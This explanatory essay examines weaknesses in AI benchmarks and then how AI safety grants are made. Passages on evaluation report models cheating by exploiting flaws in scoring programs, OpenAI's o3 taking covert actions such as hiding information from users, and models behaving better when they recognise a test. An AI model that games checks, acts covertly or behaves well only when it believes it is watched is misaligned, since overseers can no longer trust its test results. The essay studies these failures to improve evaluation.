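This inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good, because different visitors ask each version different questions and the scores vary slightly as a result. If the errors follow a bell curve, the top score will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations above the versions' true quality when there are two of them, 1.5 when there are ten, and 2.0 when there are 27.

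Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error, about 21 points either way, suggest a standard deviation of roughly 11 points if they are the usual 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 22 points above their average. By the formula normally used for such scores, a model with a 22-point lead over another would win only about 53% of votes against it. Even this small advantage can move a model up several places when many models have similar scores.

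Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so part of any gain would have come from choosing a better model. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart. Even when versions differ, the winner's score is partly luck. Choosing a version using one set of votes, then scoring it only on later votes, would in principle fix this. Singh and colleagues instead want the site to publish the scores of all the versions a company tests.

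Companies also received unequal amounts of data from the site. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models whose parameters anyone can download received 30% between them. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. As they disclosed, many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models competed on the site. However, their experiments are fairly easy to check, and their affiliation does not affect the arithmetic of choosing the best score.

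### Faulty tests and cheating models

A benchmark score that isn't due to luck can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed how 445 articles from leading conferences handled construct validity in language model benchmarks. They warn that a weak link between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is supposed to measure can misdirect research and lead to bad policy, and they offer a checklist for benchmark makers.

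Even a narrow skill is hard to test well. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, with automated checks to decide whether each answer works. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a 2026 page by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had checks that rejected some correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. These faults can reverse a ranking, because a model that reproduces the published solution from its training data will pass, while one that solves the problem correctly in an unexpected way may fail.

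The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that models tended to fail. But those problems matter most for ranking the leading models, which have all solved the easy ones.

Models can also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, must decide how to count such attempts when it measures a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

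Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four without cheating, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if the tester discards those attempts. The model's time horizon is shorter than eight hours if cheating counts as failure, and longer under the other two rules. METR faced this problem in June 2026, when it published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each scoring cheating differently. It did not consider the figures robust.

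The right way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know what useful work the model can do should count cheating as failure. A separate count of how often the model cheated would be more informative for someone worried about what it might do against its operator's wishes.

### Safetywashing

Safety researchers also use benchmarks, to test whether a model tells the truth, treats groups fairly or refuses to help a criminal. These qualities are often harder to define than accuracy in speech recognition. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether progress on such tests was separate from AI's general progress. They use the term to mean presenting an ordinary improvement in a model's abilities as an improvement in safety.

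Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capability score. They took the models' results on 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning, put them on a common scale, and applied principal component analysis, a method for finding the main pattern in a table of numbers. With only two tests, one could draw each model as a point on a chart, with its mathematics score on one axis and its reasoning score on the other. If models that are good at one are usually good at the other, the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the line that runs along the cloud, and a model's capability score is its position on that line. With 12 tests, the same calculation finds a line through 12 dimensions. In the 26 chat models they studied, this line accounted for 71% of the variation in scores.

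They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two orders. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety, four of the models differ by one place. The Spearman correlation subtracts six times the sum of the squared differences, divided by n(n² − 1), from 1:

1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

Identical orders give 1, and exactly opposite orders give −1. The table shows some of the results, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score means a safer model.

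| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages of text | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
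| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability tests was 0.68. A company could therefore raise its scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a larger model. The tests whose scores did not rise with capability mostly measured what a model tends to do rather than what it knows; a model can recognise a moral rule and still break it in a game.

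The low correlations are less certain than the high ones. With 26 models, the correlation of 0.29 for CrowS-Pairs has a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.6, while the 0.82 for ETHICS has an interval of about 0.6 to 0.9. The true uncertainty is greater, because several models came from the same companies and so were not independent. A low correlation with capability also does not make a benchmark good, since a test that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation of about zero.

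### How the scoring rule creates the problem

The choice of formula can matter. When a model is well calibrated, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so a lower score is better.

Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. It is perfectly calibrated. Model B is right 90% of the time but always claims to be 99% sure, so it is overconfident. Their Brier scores are:

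A: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

B: 0.9 × (0.99 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.99 − 0)² = 0.098

B does better despite being worse calibrated because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score in chat models. The correlation fell to 0.20 when they measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, because accuracy barely changes, but it becomes misleading when a company uses it to compare a new model with an old one.

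The problem also depends on which half of a benchmark people report. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that can be answered from the accompanying text and some that cannot. Scores on the unanswerable questions correlated with capability at −0.37, and scores on the answerable ones at 0.77. BBQ's makers included the answerable questions for comparison, but Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind and other developers have reported scores on them as evidence of safety.

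They suggest three reasons for safetywashing: people assume that work by well-known safety researchers must be about safety, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe ordinary AI research as safety research because grantmakers are looking for it. They don't estimate how often the last of these happens, but it is plausible, since a grantmaker who sees a higher score on a benchmark with "truthful" in its name may not know how much of the rise came from a more capable model.

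### A later test with more models

The models in *Safetywashing* are several generations old. Desai and colleagues ran a newer and broader test on the 48 benchmarks left after they removed the saturated ones and four whose results depended on formatting. They checked whether benchmarks said to measure the same thing rank models in the same order, rather than using a capability score.

Capability benchmarks generally ranked models similarly, but the rankings were about as similar across subjects as within them, so tests of "reasoning" and "knowledge" may be measuring much the same ability. Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently, even when they shared a label. Two tests of bias, for example, could produce almost unrelated rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, though the correlation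 with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

This supports Ren and colleagues' central claim and helps explain the result for BBQ. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at detecting missing information. Models' BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias measure companies report when they release a model.

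Scoring method also mattered. Benchmarks that use a second language model to judge answers produced similar rankings, whatever they were meant to measure, and a shared scoring format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. A team that does well on several such benchmarks may have learned what kinds of answers the judging model rates highly.

Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Bias may consist of several unrelated faults, in which case good tests of it should disagree. Doctors assess a newborn's health by adding up scores for five signs, including pulse and breathing, and the total is useful even if the signs do not rise and fall together. A funder who pays for "less bias" still needs to say which kind, because an improvement on one test may not carry over to another.

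In tests of refusal, models that refused dangerous requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusing dangerous requests but be useless, so neither refusal rate means much without the other.

### Useless, or only a bad target?

A benchmark can measure something valuable and still be a bad target for safety funding. If TruthfulQA really measures whether a model avoids falsehoods, users should care about its score, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger network. But the score does not show how much of the improvement safety research caused, which economists would call the treatment effect of the research. Ren and colleagues are concerned with where additional funding should go. If models become more truthful as they become more capable, companies will probably solve the problem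 through their ordinary work, and safety researchers should spend their time on problems that remain or get worse, such as sycophancy.

There are three reasons not to apply this rule mechanically. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, not on how well they perform. If scores rise from 10% to 20% as models improve, the correlation could be 1, but the best model would still fail four times out of five. The pattern may also change once models are more capable than any in the study. Finally, a problem that will eventually solve itself can do a lot of harm before it does.

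Some researchers also use these tests for a different purpose. Ren and colleagues include QuALITY in their study because it is used in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor. In such an experiment, a person who has not read a long passage might try to get the right answers from a model that has. The experiment measures how much the supervision method helps the person, and the model's own score is only one input. The correlation of 0.89 shows that the model's score reflects capability, as anyone designing the experiment would expect, but it is little evidence of whether the supervision method works. Ren and colleagues reply that, in practice, much of this research has turned into ways of getting better answers to mathematics problems and quizzes.

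A funder can keep a benchmark that correlates with capability if it removes the part of the score that capability explains. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point of capability comes with five extra points for truthfulness. A company releases a model with two more points for capability and 13 more for truthfulness. Capability alone would predict ten of the 13, so at most three are likely to be due to safety work. A better test is to apply a safety method to one copy of a model and compare it with an unchanged copy.

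Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such rules. They point to research on whether image classifiers can cope with blurred or damaged pictures, where early studies used scores that controlled for general accuracy but later ones drifted to simpler scores that did not. They therefore prefer benchmarks on which greater capability does not help.

### When a model recognises the test

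Even a benchmark unrelated to capability can fail if the model behaves differently during tests. Safety tests often contain clues, such as an invented company, an unusually convenient chance to misbehave or a question that resembles a published benchmark. A language model can learn to recognise these clues from its training data, which may include papers about AI testing.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 10% of situations that look real to it and 1% of those that look like tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its measured rate of harm will be:

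0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If the next version recognises every test, the measured rate will fall to 1%. The benchmark will show a large improvement in safety, although the model will be as harmful as before in real use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an area under the curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. People scored 0.92. The study shows that models could tell the difference when asked, but not that they did so unprompted or changed their behaviour as a result.

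Schoen and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding information from the user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions fell when the researchers made the model seem more aware of being tested, and rose when they made it seem less aware. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

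Anthropic found something similar in 2025 when it examined its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model before release. Its researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that seemed to represent the idea that a situation was fake. In some tests, the model then misbehaved more often. This kind of intervention is better evidence than the model's written reasoning, which may leave out what influences its behaviour. But suppressing a pattern may also disturb other parts of the model, so the increase in misbehaviour is not an exact measure of how the model would behave in real use.

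The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of independent experts writes for governments, concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often and that reliable safety testing before release had become harder. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use, but the next generation of models may learn to recognise those too.

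A funder comparing two safety methods needs more than their benchmark scores. If one method cuts harmful behaviour from 5% to 1% but also doubles how often the model recognises a test, the funder cannot tell how much safer the model has become, because it may be behaving better only when it thinks it is being tested. The researchers would have to repeat the comparison on cases that the model takes for real use, or check its behaviour after release.

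## How AI safety grants are decided

If benchmark scores are a poor guide to safety, funders need another way to choose which research to support. Most charities in the field leave the choice to a small number of grantmakers, who find, assess and recommend grants and often know the applicants personally. These grantmakers can decide much faster than NIH, but there is little evidence about how well they choose.

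### Who pays for AI safety research

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments cover two or three years.

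The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of that as AI funding. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* puts the fund's total since 2019 at over $152 million.

The table compares some of the larger and better-known funders. The outside estimates are rough, and some money may appear twice because funders also give through one another.

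| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (technical safety, security and fieldbuilding) | $351 million | Over $1 billion | The funder |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Outside estimate |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (all causes) | $34 million | $20 million to $40 million | The funder |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Outside estimate |
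| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Outside estimate |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Outside estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Outside estimate |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving gave more than twice as much in 2025 as the other six combined, so its procedures matter more than anyone else's.

### From open calls to recruiting founders

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team published a detailed call for proposals on several research topics. According to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the team thought progress now depended mainly on having enough money and people to pursue useful lines of research, rather than on finding them. The call helped raise Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made more than 200 grants averaging under $800,000 each.

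This was close to a directed programme, since the funder chose the topics and researchers proposed projects. Coefficient Giving has since put more effort into starting organisations. Its grantmakers look for work that nobody is doing, then for someone to lead it. One of its teams closed an open call on AI governance to free staff for this. Through Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving looks for founders of ambitious safety projects, and it thinks many of these founders currently work at the leading AI companies.

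Berger says that helping to create an organisation initially takes far more staff time per dollar than funding an existing one, but can prove worthwhile later because the new organisation can use much larger grants. He also warns funders against thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". ARPA programme directors face the same temptation.

Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after its first conversation with him. The grant is for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

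Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. That is more than the technical team gave in all of 2025, and about 200 times that year's average grant.

Both grants rely heavily on track record. Irving's is in AI safety, while Tsimerman's is in mathematics, so his medal is better evidence that other mathematicians will listen to him than that their work will make AI safer. Coefficient Giving called Tsimerman's $10 million an initial grant, so it can stop funding the institute if it disappoints, whereas a mistake about Resolution would cost much more.

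Two people who spend days investigating a grant may learn more than a panel that spends an hour on it. But nobody else has to approve the grant, so a blind spot they share may go unnoticed. In studies of science, returns tend to diminish as awards grow, which is some reason to doubt very large ones. However, a new laboratory that needs computing power and must compete with AI companies for staff cannot start very small.

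Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also encouraged two existing grantees to propose something bigger. Staff then recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. In ordinary grant review, by contrast, applicants decide how much to ask for and reviewers approve or reject the request.

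### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) combines the opinions of several evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, using an algorithm named the S-process, short for simulation process. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Each recommender estimates how valuable another dollar would be to an applicant who has already received a given amount. The value usually falls as the amount grows, because applicants pay for their most useful work first.

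Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, gives two rules for turning these estimates into grants. Everyone funds whatever they value most, and people who want to fund the same thing split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $200,000 each. The table shows how they value the first and second $100,000 for three applicants.

| Applicant | Ana: first $100,000 | Ana: second $100,000 | Ben: first $100,000 | Ben: second $100,000 |
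|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Testing team | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Lone researcher | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Ana and Ben both want to give the laboratory its first $100,000, so they pay $50,000 each. Ana then gives the laboratory another $100,000, and Ben gives the researcher $100,000. Each has $50,000 left. The testing team is next on both lists, so they each give it $50,000. The laboratory ends up with $200,000, and the testing team and the researcher with $100,000 each.

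A committee that averaged the two sets of values would instead fund the four blocks of $100,000 with the highest averages: the laboratory's two (8 and 5.5) and the testing team's two (5.5 and 4.5). The researcher, with an average of 4, would get nothing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. This is a bit like giving every panel member several golden tickets. Among rejected machine-learning papers, Wang found that choosing by the panel mean worked better than backing a lone enthusiast, but nobody seems to have made the same comparison for safety grants. SFF could try, since its recommenders enter their values for each applicant into its software.

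### Twelve recommenders and $34 million

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how the method worked in practice. SFF had 12 recommenders, with six in its main track, three in a freedom track and three in a fairness track. It also simulated a recommender using the average of their values. About a tenth of the total, $3.58 million, followed this average, and the rest followed the choices of the recommenders in the three tracks.

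Tallinn assigns value curves to recommenders, as they do to applicants, to set how much he relies on each one. He can also adjust the final grants. The amounts recommended can differ greatly from what SFF planned. It expected the freedom and fairness tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each, but the three freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million and the three fairness recommenders only $1.8 million.

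The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, received $1,561,000 from the freedom track and $46,000 from the main track. The gap probably exaggerates how much the recommenders on the two tracks disagreed about MIRI. Two of the six main-track recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, run MIRI, and if they stayed out of the decision, fewer people on that track could support it. The algorithm also reduces what other recommenders give an organisation once an enthusiastic recommender has funded it.

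Almost all the recommendations were for "general support", which recipients could spend as they chose. Some were for research led by one person, such as $258,000 for work led by John Wentworth. Most of SFF's grants therefore resemble person-based awards more than project grants, although they usually go to organisations.

One weakness of the method, described by SFF's own participants, is that a recommender who expects others to fund a popular laboratory can pretend not to value it and save the money for something else. A recommender who has taken part in four SFF rounds concedes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system to some extent, but thinks others would notice.

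The other weakness is that recommenders have too little time. SFF expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours on the 2026 round, which had more than 200 applications after an initial filter. That is about nine minutes per application, not counting meetings. The recommender spent longer than that, sometimes several times as long, and still thought the process was breaking down.

### Lightcone Commons

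Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 to offer the S-process to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. For the first round, Tallinn promised up to about $10 million if other donors matched it, and Moskovitz promised about $5 million. Habryka expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations around 23 October 2026.

Evaluators do not have to look at every application, which should ease the problem of time. They receive 2% of the money that donors distribute on their advice, so an evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000. This fee rewards evaluators for convincing donors that they have good judgement. Making good grants will earn them more only if donors later learn which grants were good, which may take years in AI safety.

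### One person with a budget

Manifund, a platform founded in 2023, gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who can each fund a project without asking a committee. It can pay within days. By outside estimates, it made 234 grants in 2025 totalling about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each. Larger funders would struggle to investigate projects that small, because checking a $20,000 proposal can take almost as long as checking a $2 million one. The risk is that a regrantor will fund a friend or a bad idea and nobody will stop it, although Manifund publishes its grants, so others can object.

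The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a similar scheme. People it calls speculators can approve small grants quickly, with most of the money arriving within a month, while a full round takes six to eight months. According to SFF, more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had already won one of these grants, so an applicant who fails to interest a speculator will rarely get a full evaluation.

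On Lightcone Commons, a person with this kind of budget can get the money back. If she gives a project $10,000 and evaluators in the next round recommend at least that much for it, the first $10,000 of the new money goes to her budget instead of the project, and she can spend it on other projects. But the refund depends on the evaluators, so it encourages her to pick projects they will like. If she backs something that only she understands, she may run out of money before anyone can see that she was right.

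The Long-Term Future Fund, an older charity, makes small grants to individuals and new projects, usually between $5,000 and $200,000. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) records a round of 21 grants worth $875,150. The managers chose them by voting independently and then discussing their views. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 led them to reopen applications for two weeks. According to the fund's *August 2019* (2019), the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation for the next published round, so readers learned more about why a project's strongest supporter liked it than about why other managers had doubts. In 2026 the fund was reorganising and warned of delays, but it planned to contribute about $2 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

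### Government calls for proposals

Public funders and science foundations run more familiar competitions. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project with partners that include OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of the £27 million available. The project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and has announced 60 grants.

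Fewer than 8% of applicants won grants, but more than half of those shortlisted did. Reviewers therefore rejected most applicants in the first stage, when they had less to read, as at New Zealand's Marsden Fund.

ARIA, a British research agency modelled partly on DARPA, is another partner in the Alignment Project. It also set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million directed programme whose director, David Dalrymple, chose the goal of AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. The goal is clear enough for a programme, but experts disagree about whether such guarantees are possible for systems that act in the real world. If they are not, every team could do excellent work without reaching the goal.

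Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, most of them at universities. By outside estimates, it will spend about twice as much in 2026. Its competitions for grants reach academics who may never have met an AI safety grantmaker, but these academics still have to publish papers to be promoted.

### Do citations matter?

None of these charities mentions a minimum citation count or h-index for its grants. Lightcone Commons asks applicants what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, along with some practical details. Its staff give the applications star ratings before the evaluators read them. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers talk to applicants and to people who know their work.

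Early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund show that a track record can consist of things other than cited papers. In 2019 the fund gave $19,000 to Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who had written online for years and done research for clients, and $30,000 to an independent researcher who had attended several summer programmes on AI safety. Neither would have stood out in a citation database. Much early safety research also appeared on blogs and forums, which these databases mostly don't cover.

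Citations can still influence grants indirectly. A university researcher who applies to the UK AISI needs papers to keep her job, so she may choose a safety topic that will get her paper into a leading conference. Well-cited papers can also impress a grantmaker who doesn't count citations. But direct pressure to collect citations seems weaker in AI safety than in biomedicine, and three other pressures are probably stronger.

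The first comes from personal networks. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, which announced an earlier fund run by Habryka's organisation, said the fund had picked evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and people who could vouch for those applicants. An evaluator who has worked with an applicant knows things that no proposal contains, such as whether the applicant finishes projects. For Lightcone Commons, Habryka selects most evaluators, although donors can bring their own. Van Nostrand, the 2019 grantee, is now one of the evaluators.

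Money and people also move between funders and grantees. Coefficient Giving funds ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. MATS fellows can work at Coefficient Giving as junior grantmakers, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The selection criteria include having written relevant papers and attended earlier safety mentorship programmes. Berger discloses in his letter that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025.

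None of this shows that anyone favoured a friend. In a field this small, the people who understand an application will often know the person who wrote it. But networks can exclude good applicants even if every grantmaker is honest. Suppose 20 good projects come from people a grantmaker knows and 80 from strangers. If she sees the merit in 80% of the projects from people she knows and 30% of those from strangers, and funds them, she will fund 16 and 24 respectively. All 40 are good, so her record will look excellent, but she will have missed 56 good projects from strangers and only 4 from people she knows.

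Citation counts might even help here. When the Science Citation Index appeared, it helped talented scientists in little-known departments find better jobs at universities where nobody knew them. AI safety has no comparable public record for people whose work appears mainly outside journals.

The second pressure is to produce results that outsiders can easily see and understand. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* predicts that donors newly rich from AI companies will put much of their money into safe, easily explained choices and miss small or strange ones. A widely viewed video or a benchmark score is easier to show a busy donor than six months spent discovering that an idea does not work. This pressure may also tempt some applicants into safetywashing.

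The third is dependence on one funder. If Coefficient Giving loses interest in a topic, few others could replace its money, so researchers have a reason to study what they think it likes. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) already listed diversifying income as one reason for a grant to Ought, a safety research organisation that got almost all its money from two sources. SFF now offers many grantees part of their money as a matching pledge, which pays out only if other donors give too. Such pledges made up $9.7 million, or 28%, of its 2025 recommendations.

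Dependence on one funder is the easiest of the three to demonstrate, because the sums are public. The evidence that networks distort choices is mostly circumstantial. A funder could try to measure the effect by hiding applicants' names from some evaluators, but those evaluators would lose information they consider essential and might guess many of the names anyway.

### Did earlier grants work?

The most detailed independent review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), covers only 23 grants. At least two years after the Long-Term Future Fund paid the recipients, Sempere searched Google and two online forums, and contacted some of the grantees, to find out what the recipients had done.

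| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations. If Sempere judged the other grants correctly, the true share is between 48% and 74%, depending on the six whose outcomes are unknown. He spoke of a success rate of 30% to 40%, which he found disappointing but possibly right for a fund that takes risks. Those six grants received 36% of the money, so it is also hard to say how well the fund spent its budget.

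Sempere's judgements depend on what he expected as well as what the grantees achieved. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000 when his videos averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he pointed out that its value depended on whether the videos led viewers to become researchers or donors, or otherwise changed society, and he could not measure these effects. Miles also had other income, so he might have made some of the videos without the grant.

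Sempere found that people who had already done similar work seemed to do much better, which is consistent with the usual argument for funding people with a track record. Selecting on track record also favours applicants who can afford to work unpaid until they have something to show. Several grantees had left hardly any trace online, and he first took this as a sign of failure. When he followed up, some turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A quick review can therefore reward people for being visible online.

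He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. Although he was an outside reviewer, he had ties to almost a fifth of the grants. He also did not look at rejected applicants, so the review cannot show whether the fund picked better people than it turned down or whether its money changed what grantees did. Commenters said the fund had changed a lot by 2021.

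Coefficient Giving describes MATS more fully than its other success stories. MATS began in 2019 as a students' side project with a $250,000 grant, and its first group had five fellows. It now runs several groups a year, each with around 100 people, and admits 4% to 7% of applicants. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

Much of that figure could be a selection effect, because people who apply to MATS already want to work in the field and the programme accepts only about one in twenty. If 60% of those it chose would have found safety jobs anyway, the programme raised the share by only 20 percentage points. MATS could learn more by following applicants it narrowly rejected, as Bol and colleagues did with Dutch scientists. Even then, having a job in AI safety doesn't show that someone's research is useful. Some alumni may also have taken jobs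 that equally good people would otherwise have filled.

Coefficient Giving presents MATS as an example of how early bets can grow. A fair test would also count the failed small grants from the same years. Some grants are hard to classify as successes or failures because no one can observe what would have happened without them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and gained a seat on its board, hoping to influence how the company approached safety. Critics now see the grant as a serious mistake because it supported a company that went on to speed up the race to build more powerful AI. Its defenders can reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the board seat was worth having.

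The UK AISI has a better opportunity to learn from its grants. Of the 101 proposals it shortlisted, it has not announced funding for 41. In a few years, experts could judge the work of all the applicants without knowing who was funded. Selection would probably still explain part of any difference between the two groups, but the comparison would be much better evidence than a list of successful grantees.

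### The dispute over speed and staff

Funders and critics agree that many safety grants have taken too long. Coefficient Giving says it is moving faster because powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and because organisations need time to hire before an expected wave of new donations. A grant meant to influence decisions made in 2027 may be useless in 2029, even if it would have been excellent in 2026.

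A commenter on Habryka's announcement calculated that applicants to Lightcone Commons would wait two to five months for a decision, longer than at other major funders and much longer than start-ups wait for investors. Habryka replied that only the first round had a fixed deadline. He expected later decisions to take about two months on average, then two to three weeks if the platform switches to monthly rounds in 2027. He said he would be surprised if Lightcone Commons did not become the fastest funder of its size by a wide margin, though nobody can check these forecasts until the first round has finished.

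Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. At a rough guess, 30 to 60 people worldwide chose AI safety grants full-time in early 2026. That spring, Coefficient Giving told job applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. It competes with AI companies for such people, and Berger says some of them could earn millions of dollars a year there.

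Critics find the shortage puzzling. One said he could immediately name five safety organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well. SFF hires recommenders for a month or two and moves millions of dollars on their advice. Coefficient Giving could hire temporary evaluators too, unless such advice is bad, in which case SFF should stop using it.

Coefficient Giving's grantmakers reply that an organisation with a funding gap may have received a grant recently, may want money from someone else so that it depends less on one donor, or may be able to use more money but less well than another applicant could. Others are waiting for someone to review their renewal. Finding a neglected problem and persuading the right person to start an organisation takes months of work and a wide knowledge of the field. A recommender with 30 hours cannot be expected to supply these.

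The reply is convincing about new organisations but less so about renewals. If good grantees are waiting only because nobody has time to read their plans, temporary evaluators could shorten the queue and free permanent staff to look for founders.

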